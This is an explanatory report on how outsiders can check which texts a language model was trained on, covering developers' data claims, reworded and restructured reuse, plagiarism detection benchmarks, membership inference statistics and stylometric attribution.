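# Detecting Paraphrased and Restructured Reuse of Training Data: How Far Outsiders Can Check What a Model Was Trained On

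## What do developers claim about their training data, and what counts as reuse?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer feeds it an enormous quantity of writing and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts each next fragment well. All of that writing is the training corpus. It includes the general collection used in pre-training, the long first stage, and the smaller collections used later in fine-tuning, when the model learns to answer questions or write code the way the developer wants.

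Few developers publish their training corpus, but most make claims about it in court filings, technical reports and product pages. Authors use those claims to decide whether to sue, and companies use them to decide whether to buy. An auditor, meaning anyone who tries to check such a claim, usually has to work from outside. Word-for-word copying is easier to detect than reworded reuse. A novel can also reach a model as a summary, a translation, or a set of questions and answers that another model wrote from it, and a search for the novel's own sentences will then find nothing. The methods for detecting reworded reuse come from plagiarism detection, authorship studies and statistics. They differ a lot in how much access they need and in how often they would flag reuse that didn't happen.

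### Six claims and what would make them false

Claims that a developer left a work out of its training data often come from litigation. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, answered a suit by Daniel Gilbert, co-author of a book on modifying the game World of Warcraft. Anthropic admits that it downloaded books from two pirate collections, LibGen in 2021 and PiLiMi in 2022. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic says it halted a 2022 training run* (2026), the company says it used the books in research runs, stopped a run in October 2022, removed both collections and started again at a cost of about $5 million. It also says that none of its publicly released models was trained on LibGen text. That claim would be false if even one released model had LibGen text in its corpus. But proving that Claude had learned from Gilbert's book would not show that the text came from LibGen,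 because Anthropic also says it later bought a print copy for training.

Gilbert could hardly have checked any of this alone. In an earlier answer to the same suit, Anthropic (2026) admitted that any use of the book for training happened inside private systems, "not visible to Plaintiff or the public". Judge William Alsup, who heard a class action by authors over the pirated books, wrote that Anthropic "has refused to come clean" about which of them it trained on, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Denied Bid to Delay Groundbreaking AI Copyright Trial*. Outsiders should probably start by assuming that a large developer collected any given public text, so a claim to have excluded one is a claim that a filter removed it. In a separate suit over song lyrics, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it needed essentially all publicly available web text and that the lyrics came in as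 a byproduct, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026).

Licensing claims matter commercially because business customers frequently require clarity about where data came from and under what licence, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Thomson Reuters' *Thomson Technical Report* describes all of its training data and AI use as "permissively licensed". A public-domain claim is easier to check, since a single work published after the cutoff date would disprove it. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, April 2026) announced a model pre-trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931, a cutoff chosen because works up to the end of 1930 are in the US public domain. To check a licensing claim, an auditor also needs the contracts, because evidence that a text was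 in the corpus cannot show that the developer lacked permission to use it. Reworded text raises the further legal question of whether a summary of a protected book needs a licence at all.

Opt-out claims mostly concern robots.txt, a file in which a site owner lists what automated crawlers may not fetch. In June 2026, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) described a crawler that respects this file and related page-level controls. That claim is false if the crawler took blocked pages, but it can still be true if the crawler took a blocked site's article from another site that had copied it. Site owners care whether their articles are in the corpus, and most tests provide evidence only about that, not about whether the crawler obeyed the file.

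Developers' claims go furthest beyond their evidence when they concern benchmarks, the standard question sets used to score models. In practice, a claim that training data contains no benchmark questions means only that it contains none in their original words. If the questions were in the corpus, a high score may reflect recall. *FLUX* (March 2026), a paper on preparing pre-training data, promises "contamination-free inputs". Its pipeline screened about 62 million documents against nine benchmarks and removed 243. *MiST* (2026), on cybersecurity models, discards any training sample that shares a run of 13 consecutive words or tokens (a 13-gram) with a benchmark, "so that the model never sees contaminated samples in any stage". Both filters compare wording. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) had already shown that a paraphrased or translated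 test question passes such filters, and that a fairly small model of 13 billion parameters could match GPT-4's scores after training on the reworded questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) surveyed the procedures that seven major developers disclosed and found that every method they named still compares wording. Only Google, for Gemini 2.5, mentioned a check on meaning, and it gave no method.

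Microsoft AI also makes the clearest claim about rival models. It says it trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation (training on the outputs of another company's model) and put no synthetic text into pre-training. For AI-generated pages already on the web, it promises only "an effort to avoid and remove" them. Any corpus that includes web pages from 2025 could accidentally contain some rival output, so the distillation claim would be very hard to satisfy if read strictly. Thomson Reuters says only that it does not engage in "large-scale" distillation. Before testing either claim, an auditor has to decide how much rival output would violate it.

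A developer that gives a cutoff date claims that nothing in the corpus is later than that date. Some developers give several dates. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B* (2026) gives September 2025 for pre-training and May 2026 for the later stage of an August 2026 model, and Microsoft AI lists four dates by source, from June 2025 for public code to March 2026 for books and journals. These dates matter to researchers who ask a model to forecast events, because it may have read the outcomes. To avoid that problem, He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, built a suite of models from text available at each point in time. It is hard to keep later text out. An early version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws, and the larger version gives some details of the Second World War. Levine and colleagues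 point to two ways later text gets in: wrong dates in document records, and modern introductions and footnotes inside old books. They also fine-tuned talkie on synthetic chats with Claude Opus 4.6, so "pre-1931" describes only the pre-training stage.

### A scale of reuse

All six claims depend on what counts as using a text. The forms of reuse below are ordered from exact copying to loose derivation, and an invented sentence shows what each does to its source.

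| Form | The sentence becomes | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | The ferry left forty minutes late on Tuesday because a winch had jammed. | Everything |
| Near-duplicate | The ferry left 40 minutes late Tuesday because a winch had jammed. | Nearly all the wording |
| Paraphrase | A stuck winch held up Tuesday's sailing by two-thirds of an hour. | The facts, little of the wording |
| Summary | A mechanical fault delayed Tuesday's ferry. | The gist |
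| Translation | Die Fähre legte am Dienstag vierzig Minuten zu spät ab, weil eine Winde klemmte. | Facts and sentence order, none of the words |
| Question and answer | Why did Tuesday's ferry leave late? A winch had jammed. | Selected facts in a new form |
| Text generated from the source | Crews should inspect winches daily, since one jam can delay a sailing by most of an hour. | The topic, perhaps a fact |

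Paraphrased reuse means training on a reworded version of a source that keeps its meaning. Restructured reuse means training on a version in a different form, such as a summary, a translation or a set of question-and-answer pairs. In the broadest sense, it also includes new text that a model wrote when given the source as input.

Real cases are harder to classify. *Soft Contamination* found duplicates in meaning for two sets of programming problems and grouped them into seven forms, from a plain rewording to a different problem with the same underlying algorithm. Plain rewordings in the same language made up only 9.9% of the duplicates for one set and 19.3% for the other. Reuse is hard to tell from coincidence when the resemblance is loose. Microsoft AI observes that solutions to well-known programming exercises converge even when people write them independently, because there are a limited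 number of ways to do something like traverse a binary search tree.

### Why reworded text is ordinary

This can all happen without concealment. A news agency's story appears on many newspapers' sites, each with its own headline and cuts, and other sites mirror whole pages. Microsoft AI's account of its cleaning process describes the repetition typical of a web crawl: identical pages republished by several sites, near-duplicates with small formatting changes, and families of pages that share one template. The company deletes exact copies and treats documents above a similarity threshold of 0.8 as near-duplicates. When the same item appears in several datasets, it keeps the copy from the dataset it ranks highest. The surviving copy of an article may therefore come from somewhere other than the publisher's own site.

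Developers also reword text deliberately, because they are running short of good web pages and rewritten ones can make better training material. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to prompt a language model to rewrite pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. One prompt is for clear, well-structured prose in the style of Wikipedia, and another is for a conversation of questions and answers. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tested combinations of prompt, rewriting model and source pages, then used the best to produce FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens, nearly twice the size of talkie's pre-training corpus. Cosmopedia reuses its sources less directly. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, describe one part of it as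 10,345,867 records of textbook-style and other expository text that a model generated from web-page excerpts, each with its prompt and a note of its source and intended audience.

Cosmopedia's records let outsiders trace a passage back to the page it was based on, but they can no longer do so once a developer mixes such data into a private corpus. NVIDIA has been fairly open about its sources. The Decoder's *Nvidia reveals what really goes into a modern multimodal model* reports that the training data for one NVIDIA model draws on Qwen, Kimi and other developers' models. Disclosure laws have not produced much detail so far. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, notes that OpenAI's statement under California law lists synthetic data as one category among several.

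Rewriting can also make a developer's claim false without the developer knowing. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination* found that synthetic data generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overlapped with test questions. A developer could buy or download such data, run a 13-gram filter and sincerely report no contamination.

### What an auditor can compare

An auditor can compare the source with the training corpus, compare it with text the model generates, or measure the model's statistical behaviour when it processes the source.

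Comparing text with the corpus is the most direct method and can in principle detect every form of reuse in the table, if the matching is good enough. It requires access to the corpus, which normally takes the developer's cooperation or a court order.

Comparing a model's output with existing writing requires only the text that the model produces. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI told a court in October 2026 that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one per 830,000 chats. This rate gives some indication of how often users receive copied articles but very little of what is in the corpus, since OpenAI defended its pre-training on news articles as a transformative use in the same brief. Filters make the comparison even less informative. Anthropic says that it still keeps LibGen text as reference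 data so that it can block Claude outputs that match existing writing. With such a filter in place, a model might have memorised a book without the copied text ever reaching users.

Comparing a source with a model's behaviour means testing whether the model predicts the source suspiciously well. Using such evidence to judge whether a text was in the training corpus is called membership inference. Texts in the corpus are called members, and all others are non-members.

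### Probabilities, errors and what "not used" means

A language model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The auditor looks up the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. Suppose the four tokens of a phrase get probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The average loss is about 1.04. If training on the phrase raised those probabilities to 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, the average loss would fall to about 0.16. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. In this example, perplexity would fall from about 2.8 to about 1.2.

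Training lowers a model's loss on its corpus, so documents in the corpus (members) tend to have lower loss than comparable non-members. A model has memorised a passage when it has learned the particular wording, beyond what it could predict from its general knowledge of the language and subject. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, and a syndicated story may appear in the corpus hundreds of times. But low loss alone doesn't show that a document is a member, because a model can easily predict a cliché or a standard legal clause without having trained on that document.

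How much of this an auditor can measure depends on their level of access. A person using a chatbot sees only generated text. Some services also return token probabilities. Niu and colleagues mainly study this setting, though one of their measures needs the model's probabilities for every possible next token. To audit fine-tuning, they also query the model from before it was fine-tuned. An auditor with the weights can compute any of these quantities, and one with access to the corpus may not need them.

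An auditor needs a hypothesis test to turn a loss into an accusation. The null hypothesis, which the auditor tries to disprove, is that the developer did not train on the text. The test flags a text if the text's score passes a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of non-members (texts not in the training data) that the test wrongly flags, and the true positive rate is the share of members that it catches. Neither rate is the share of accusations that are wrong. For example, if 1,000 of 10,000 books were in the corpus, a test with a true positive rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 200 members and 90 non-members, so nearly a third of its accusations would be false.

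The null hypothesis, that a model was not trained on a given text, is hard to define. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make it exact by imagining a developer who has collected a text and flips a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. The null hypothesis is the world in which the developer deleted it. They also ask whether "not trained on this text" should cover a corpus that contains something very close to it. This question is the main difficulty in detecting reworded reuse. If a developer trained on a detailed summary of a book but never on the book itself, the book is a non-member, and a test that flags it has by definition produced a false positive, even though the book's author would say the test was right.

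Researchers often summarize a test's performance with the AUC, the probability that the test scores a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC is convenient for comparing methods, but it can mislead when a test is used to support an accusation, because it averages over every threshold, including those with false positive rates too high for a court to accept. A test with a respectable AUC may catch almost no members at a false positive rate of 1%, so the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate is more useful.

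## How do plagiarism detectors find reworded passages?

Plagiarism detection software compares a suspicious document with a large collection of possible sources and reports the passages that match. An auditor with access to a training corpus searches in the opposite direction, starting with a source such as a book and looking for a reworded version among billions of passages. The steps are nearly the same, and plagiarism researchers have measured how well each one works on paraphrased text.

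### Retrieval, alignment and filtering

Source retrieval is the search for possible sources. Comparing every sentence of an essay with every sentence in a library would take far too long, so the software turns the essay into queries, runs them against an index of the library, and keeps the ten or hundred highest-scoring documents. If the true source is not among them, the software won't compare it with the essay in the later steps.

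Text alignment finds which passages in the suspicious document correspond to passages in one candidate. Typically the software splits both documents into sentences or paragraphs, scores every pair for similarity, and keeps the pairs above a threshold. A 200-sentence essay and a 300-sentence source make 60,000 pairs, which a computer handles easily.

Filtering then joins neighbouring matches into a single passage and drops those that are too short or isolated to mean much, such as stock phrases. Strict filtering removes false matches, but it also removes real ones when the borrower took only a sentence or two.

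### Matching words

The oldest similarity scores count shared word n-grams, such as trigrams (runs of three words). The sentence "The committee rejected the proposal because the costs were too high" has 11 words and therefore 9 trigrams, from "the committee rejected" to "were too high". Changing "proposal" to "plan" alters the three trigrams that contain that word, so the two versions share 6 of 12 distinct trigrams. This one-word change lowers the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items, from 1 to 0.5.

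"Because it was too expensive, the panel turned the plan down" means the same as the original but shares no trigram with it, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.

Full lists of n-grams are too bulky for large collections, so MinHash, a standard method for finding near-duplicates, replaces each document's list with a short fingerprint. It uses a hash function, which converts each n-gram into an arbitrary-looking number and always gives the same number for the same n-gram. The software hashes all the n-grams in a document and keeps only the smallest number. The smallest number across two documents is equally likely to come from any of their distinct n-grams, and the documents have the same minimum exactly when it comes from an n-gram they share. The chance of a match therefore equals the Jaccard similarity, which is one half for the committee and its "plan". Repeating this with 128 different hash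 functions produces a fingerprint of 128 numbers, and the share of numbers that match estimates the similarity with a standard error of about 0.04.

Comparing every pair of fingerprints would still be slow, so the software cuts each fingerprint into bands, for example 16 bands of 8 numbers, and compares two documents only if at least one band matches exactly. For documents with similarity s, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁶. That is about 95% at a similarity of 0.8, the threshold Microsoft AI uses for near-duplicates, and about 6% at 0.5. At a similarity of 0, the probability is 0 apart from accidental collisions, so MinHash can't find the reworded passage about the panel that turned the plan down, however many hash functions it uses.

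### Matching meaning

Word overlap is a poor guide to meaning. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, Wahle (2025) pairs "Avoid procrastination" with "Stop postponing what you seek to do", which means the same but shares no words with it. He also deletes "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do", which reverses the advice. The two versions still have a trigram Jaccard similarity of 0.57, which is higher than the score for the harmless change from "proposal" to "plan".

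Sentence embeddings attempt to score similarity in meaning directly. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a neural network computes from a text. The network is trained to produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The usual score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and around 0 when the texts are unrelated. A good embedding model should give "the expensive plan" and "the costly proposal" a high score.

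An embedding model will also place some passages that are not paraphrases close to the original. "The committee approved the proposal because the costs were low" shares a subject, a setting and most of its vocabulary with the original, so it may score as high as a real paraphrase. Two researchers who write independently about the same problem will also produce paragraphs with similar embeddings. Someone has to choose a threshold that separates passages with the same content from passages that only share a topic, and a threshold that works on one collection can fail on another.

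A slower but usually more accurate option is to ask a large language model whether one passage rewords the other. This is only practical for a shortlist of passage pairs.

### The PAN tests

PAN, a workshop series on text forensics, ran plagiarism competitions from 2009 to 2015 and revived them in 2025 for text that language models had reworded. Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues built the 2025 test, described in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (2025), from 100,000 papers on arXiv, a public archive of scientific papers. They paired each paper with the most similar other paper they could find. In three-quarters of the pairs, they replaced some paragraphs of one paper with paraphrases of paragraphs from the other. Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral, three openly available model families, wrote the paraphrases. In another fifth of the pairs, a model reworded some of the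 paper's own paragraphs without borrowing anything, to catch detectors that merely react to machine-written prose. They left the remaining 5% unchanged. The final dataset had 78,038 pairs.

Competitors received both papers, so this tested only alignment. The table shows recall (the share of plagiarised text that a method flagged) and precision (the share of flagged text that was plagiarised), both weighted by passage length. The organisers also ran the methods on an older PAN collection, which they date to 2015 in the abstract of their overview but label PAN12 in their results.

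| Method | Recall, 2025 data | Precision, 2025 data | Recall, older data | Precision, older data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' Linq embeddings | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Foshan University team (embeddings) | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Team jrluo (word overlap, then a classifier) | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Organisers' 2012 n-gram matcher | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.99 |

The "up to 0.8 recall and 0.5 precision" reported in the abstract comes from the organisers' own Linq baseline. None of the four competing teams reached a recall above 0.57. When every passage counts equally regardless of length, Linq's precision drops to 0.45, so more than half of the passages it flagged were wrong.

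The embedding methods did much worse on the older data, though Linq's overall score exaggerates its decline. PAN's combined score, plagdet, is F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) divided by log₂(1 + g), where g is the average number of separate detections for each plagiarised passage. Linq's plagdet fell from 0.61 to 0.17, but its F1 fell only from about 0.68 to 0.55. The rest of the drop came from reporting each passage in about eight pieces. Greiner-Petter and colleagues say the paragraph splitting they used was unsuitable for the older collection. The Foshan team's method reported each passage about once, so split detections don't explain the collapse in its score.

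The 2025 results on false accusations are probably more important for an auditor. Two of the organisers' embedding baselines, built on the Qwen2 and Llama models, flagged innocently reworded paragraphs more often than plagiarised ones, about twice as often in Llama's case. The organisers attribute this to having paired papers that were already close in topic, since those two methods did not separate similarity of topic from copying. The competing teams' methods did better. An auditor searching a corpus for a book will face the same difficulty, because the passages most similar to the book will include plenty of independent writing on its subject.

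*Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for changing the previous year's task. Replacing paragraphs inside a genuine paper was unrealistic, simple embedding comparisons found the replacements fairly easily, and exact passage boundaries matter less once a model has rewritten everything. The 2026 competition therefore tested source retrieval for papers that a model had written from start to finish.

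For *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026) had four models merge two to four source papers into a new one. Each model combined the first two sources, then added any others one at a time. Competitors had to find the sources of 200 such papers in a collection of 100,000.

Keyword search was a strong baseline. BM25, a formula that ranks documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight, put 58% of the true sources in its top ten and 78% in its top hundred, compared with 45% and 73% for Linq embeddings. Greiner-Petter and colleagues think BM25 did well because physics and computer science papers contain many specific terms that survive heavy paraphrasing. Numbers survive too, and a method that matched only numerical values put 17% of the sources in its top ten.

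The winning team, JLP, combined BM25 with embeddings and ranked 85% of the sources in the top ten and 96% in the top hundred. It used each sentence of the suspicious paper as a separate query, which worked better than using any longer passage. Even in a paper merged from four sources, a single sentence often comes from only one of them.

These figures are likely optimistic for real cases. The organisers had language models select the 200 papers partly because their sources were still recoverable. They also built a less controlled set of 543 papers, each written from three sources in one go. On that set, the best system put 80% of the sources in its top ten, but there were more papers on which every system failed, and the organisers were unsure whether some of those papers still contained enough of their sources to count as plagiarism. JLP did not submit code, so its method was not part of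 that test. Every suspicious paper in the competition was also plagiarised. Bevendorff and colleagues had planned to include authentic papers with no source in the collection, but these were left out, so the results show how often a system finds a source that exists but give no false positive rate.

### Commercial checkers and PlagBench

Most people know this technology through commercial products. In *Testing of Support Tools for Plagiarism Detection*, Foltýnek, Dlabolová and colleagues (2020) tested 15 web-based systems on material in eight languages. Some were useful, but the systems did not catch all plagiarism and at times flagged text that was not plagiarised.

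*Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2021) tested Turnitin, the market leader, and PlagScan, a strong performer in an earlier comparison, on passages from Wikipedia, arXiv papers and student theses. The passages were either unaltered or reworded by SpinBot and SpinnerChief, tools that mostly replace words with synonyms. Turnitin's average match for Wikipedia text was 98.7% when the text was unaltered, 74.5% after SpinnerChief's default setting, 50.1% after its stronger setting and 30.2% after SpinBot. PlagScan's figures, in the same order, were 65.0%, 19.1%, 3.1% and 0.5%. Both systems also reported some random matches as plagiarism, so their real performance was slightly worse.

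Turnitin matched only 5.4% of the thesis text even when nobody had changed a word, apparently because its index held few of the theses. A low score can therefore mean that the text is original, that someone reworded it, or that the source is not in the index.

Swapping in synonyms breaks a larger share of long n-grams than short ones, because an n-gram survives only if all its words do. SpinnerChief's stronger setting replaced about 19% of words. If the swaps fell at random, about 52% of trigrams would survive but only 6% of 13-grams. A 500-word passage would still have around 30 intact 13-grams. Some developers guard against benchmark contamination by discarding any text that shares a single 13-gram, and a filter like that would very likely catch the passage. Language models rewrite whole sentences, which may leave no 13-gram intact.

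In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) had GPT-4o disguise the content of 480 research papers as new proposals. They submitted 36 of the proposals to Turnitin, which identified none of the sources. OpenScholar, an academic search system with embeddings of passages from 45 million papers, also found none of them. When GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given a proposal together with its source, it recognised the plagiarism about 89% of the time. When the models had to find the source themselves through an academic search engine, Claude's accuracy fell to 51% and GPT-4o's to 69%. Gupta and Pruthi conclude that finding the source is the main obstacle, and their data support that. However, all 480 proposals were plagiarised, so a model that labelled every proposal plagiarised would have scored 100%.

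*PlagBench* (Lee, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) also includes innocent cases. The researchers had three language models paraphrase and summarise scientific abstracts, short stories and news items. For the innocent cases, the models wrote new text from the source's first two sentences and two of its keywords, so the topic matched but the details didn't. The table covers their test of 810 pairs, half of them innocent, and pools the results from the three models that wrote the texts.

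| Detector | Copies caught | Paraphrases caught | Summaries caught | Innocent pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99% | 94% | 16% | 10% |
| Research detector from 2023 | 82% | 84% | 85% | 20% |
| Prepostseo (commercial) | 52% | 14% | 4% | 4% |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 37% | 3% | 1% | 0% |

GPT-4 Turbo's 16% for summaries understates how much plagiarism it noticed, because it had to name the type of plagiarism, and language models in this test mostly mislabelled short summaries as paraphrases. GPTZero missed 63% of the word-for-word copies, which rewording cannot explain. Lee and colleagues suggest that the commercial tools may have failed to fetch the sources from the internet, or that they rely on simple string matching.

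Detectors that caught reworded text also flagged innocent text, at rates of 10% and 20%. When people checked the dataset, they were also sometimes unsure, and all the annotators agreed on only 52% of the judgements about paraphrases, compared with 87% for innocent pairs. Lee and colleagues think annotators differ on how much rewording still preserves the meaning, and a court would have to settle the same question.

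### Searching a trillion tokens

The PAN 2026 collection held 100,000 papers. At roughly 10,000 tokens each, that is about a billion tokens, and pre-training corpora run to trillions.

Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) show in *SoftMatcha 2* that a limited form of reworded search is already fast on FineWeb-Edu, a public corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. Building the index took 53.8 hours on one large server and filled 21.6 terabytes of disk. A query of up to ten tokens typically takes about a tenth of a second. The program looks for versions of the query with similar words substituted, inserted or deleted. It stays fast by extending the query one word at a time and dropping any variant that doesn't occur in the corpus. It would probably find the version in which the committee rejected the plan, but it would miss the one in which the panel turned the plan down, because it keeps the query's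 word order and compares individual words. Yoneda and colleagues note that it also cannot match "U.S." with "United States".

In a search for benchmark questions in FineWeb-Edu, exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions, and the softer search flagged another 36. Of those 36, 29 were judged real when checked by hand: 18 had small changes such as an added comma, and 11 had different numbers in the same problem. That is a precision of 81%, but for edits much lighter than a paraphrase.

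To find full paraphrases, an auditor would split the corpus into passages, embed them, and store the resulting vectors. At 100 tokens a passage, FineWeb-Edu has about 14 billion passages. If each vector has 768 numbers of four bytes each, they would fill about 43 terabytes, which a developer or a well-funded expert witness could handle. The auditor would then embed each passage of the book, fetch its nearest neighbours, and have a language model judge whether each pair is a paraphrase. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination* proposes this procedure for benchmark questions, with GPT-4 as the judge.

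The main problem is precision. A novel of 100,000 tokens has 1,000 passages, which makes 14 trillion possible pairs with the corpus. A method that wrongly matched one unrelated pair in a billion would still return 14,000 false matches. Fetching only the ten nearest neighbours of each passage cuts the pairs to 10,000. If 50 of them are real paraphrases and the judge performs as GPT-4 Turbo did in PlagBench, it would correctly flag about 47 pairs and wrongly flag about 950, so only about one flag in twenty would be right. For nine flags in ten to be right, the judge could wrongly flag only about 5 of the other 9,950 pairs, or one in 2,000. Current models presumably judge better than GPT-4 Turbo did, but the PlagBench detection test used only 405 pairs without plagiarism, too few to measure an error rate that low.

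Filtering would help a lot when someone has reworded a chapter from beginning to end. If thirty consecutive passages of the novel match thirty consecutive passages of one document in the corpus, the matches are probably not a coincidence, even if each one is weak. Filtering would help much less with a one-page summary, or with question-and-answer pairs scattered over thousands of records.

All of these methods need both texts. In *How Large Language Models are Transforming Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2022) asked people whether single passages were original or machine-paraphrased. For paraphrases by GPT-3, people were right 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Even a perfect answer would show only that a machine had reworded something, not whose text it was. A novelist who suspects that a developer trained on a paraphrase of her book has nothing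 to compare it with unless the developer or a court opens the private training corpus, or the model itself generates something close to the book.

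## Can writing style show whose text a model learned from?

A novelist who can't see a model's training data can still ask the model to write. If the output sounds like the novelist's prose but repeats none of its sentences, plagiarism software has nothing to match. Stylometry, which identifies authors by measurable writing habits, might show whether the resemblance is real, because it needs only samples of an author's work.

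### Measuring an author's habits

Most stylometric methods count function words such as "the", "of", "but" and "upon". Writers use these words constantly, whatever the subject, and rarely think about them. In 1963 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used them to attribute the disputed *Federalist* papers, essays defending the proposed US constitution, to James Madison. Alexander Hamilton, the other candidate, often wrote "upon", while Madison hardly ever did.

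Burrows's Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows introduced in 2002, combines many such words into one distance between texts. It starts from a reference collection by many authors, which gives each common word an average frequency μ and a standard deviation σ. If a word has frequency f in text X, its z-score there is z(X) = (f − μ) / σ. The distance between texts X and Y, over n words, is

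Δ(X, Y) = (1/n) × Σ |z(X) − z(Y)|

Real studies use a hundred words or more. Here is the calculation for three, with invented frequencies per 100 words and z-scores in brackets.

| Word | μ | σ | Disputed text | Author A | Author B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 6.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 (−1.0) | 5.5 (−0.5) | 6.5 (+0.5) |
| of | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 (−1.0) | 2.6 (−0.8) | 3.5 (+1.0) |
| but | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 (+1.5) | 0.7 (+1.0) | 0.4 (−0.5) |

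The distance to author A is (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.4, and the distance to author B is (1.5 + 2.0 + 2.0) / 3, or about 1.8. Delta therefore attributes the text to A. Dividing by σ keeps "the" from outweighing the rarer words.

Authorship attribution picks the candidate whose writing is nearest to the disputed text, so it always produces a name, even when the true author is not on the list. Authorship verification tests whether one particular person wrote the text. The impostors method, which Moshe Koppel and Yaron Winter published in 2014, does this with decoys, which are comparable texts by people who certainly did not write the disputed one. In each round, the software picks a random subset of the words it counts, and the candidate wins if their writing is closer to the disputed text than every decoy is. With ten decoys, a candidate with no special resemblance would win about 9 rounds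 in 100, so a candidate who wins 80 probably wrote the text. This only works if the decoys are similar in genre and period. A candidate who is the only children's author in the comparison may win because of subject matter.

Intrinsic plagiarism detection uses the same measurements inside a single document. The software slides a window of a few hundred words through an essay and flags passages whose style differs from the rest. It doesn't need a source text for comparison, but it can't identify where a flagged passage came from. A long quotation or a change of co-author can also trigger a flag. The method is of little use on a training corpus, where every document has a different author.

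### One language model per author

In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced word counts with a language model's average loss (cross-entropy), a method they call predictive comparison. They trained a small model with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, for each of eight authors (Austen, Baum, Dickens, Fitzgerald, Melville, Thompson, Twain and Wells). They trained each model from scratch, so it had processed no other writer's prose.

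For each author, the researchers held out one book at random and sampled 643,041 tokens from the others. They trained each of the eight models until its loss on those tokens fell to 3.0, so that the models were comparable. Then they measured every model's loss on the held-out books, and repeated the procedure with ten random seeds. Every time, the model trained on the same author's other books had the lowest loss on the held-out book.

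The losses also give a distance between two authors, which is the extra loss each author's model has on the other's text, averaged over the two models. For example, if Baum's model has a loss of 3.2 on Baum and 3.5 on Thompson, and Thompson's has 3.2 on Thompson and 3.6 on Baum, the distance is (0.3 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.35. Stropkay and colleagues found that Baum and Thompson, who both wrote Oz books, were relatively close and that Austen and Thompson were far apart.

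Some of the perfect score came from subject matter. For example, a model trained on Melville presumably predicts passages about whales better. The models still learned author-specific patterns for six of the eight authors when the researchers replaced all function words with a placeholder, for five when they replaced the content words instead, and for three when they left only parts of speech. All three altered versions separated authors less well than the full text.

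The Oz series provided a harder test. Its fifteenth book first appeared under L. Frank Baum's name, but scholars now credit Ruth Plumly Thompson, who continued the series. The model trained on Thompson's undisputed Oz books had a lower loss on the disputed book than the model trained on Baum's. Each model also had a lower loss than the other on a non-Oz book by its own author, so some of what it had learned carried over to new content. However, the test compared only two candidate authors, and scholars already accepted the answer.

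The method also needs a lot of text. The training sample for each author is roughly 480,000 words, or about five novels, and many authors have not written that much.

### What a resemblance proves

In this experiment, each model had its low loss on a book it had never trained on, so an auditor who took low loss as evidence that the book was in the training data would have been wrong every time. The main difficulty for an auditor is that style can't show which book was in the corpus, only that the model learned from that author or from similar writing.

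A commercial model's sources are much more mixed. The model may have learned a novelist's style from excerpts in reviews, fan fiction, parodies or the work of imitators. So if a chatbot convincingly imitates a novelist, this shows that its training data included something in that style, but the developer could still truthfully say that it excluded the novelist's books.

A researcher could separate these routes by training pairs of models that differ only in whether the corpus includes an author's books, with the reviews and fan writing left in both, and then scoring each model's imitations with Delta or the impostors method. Comparing authors would not be enough, because famous authors have more fans and reviewers as well as more books in circulation. A model might therefore imitate them better even if it never trained on their books.

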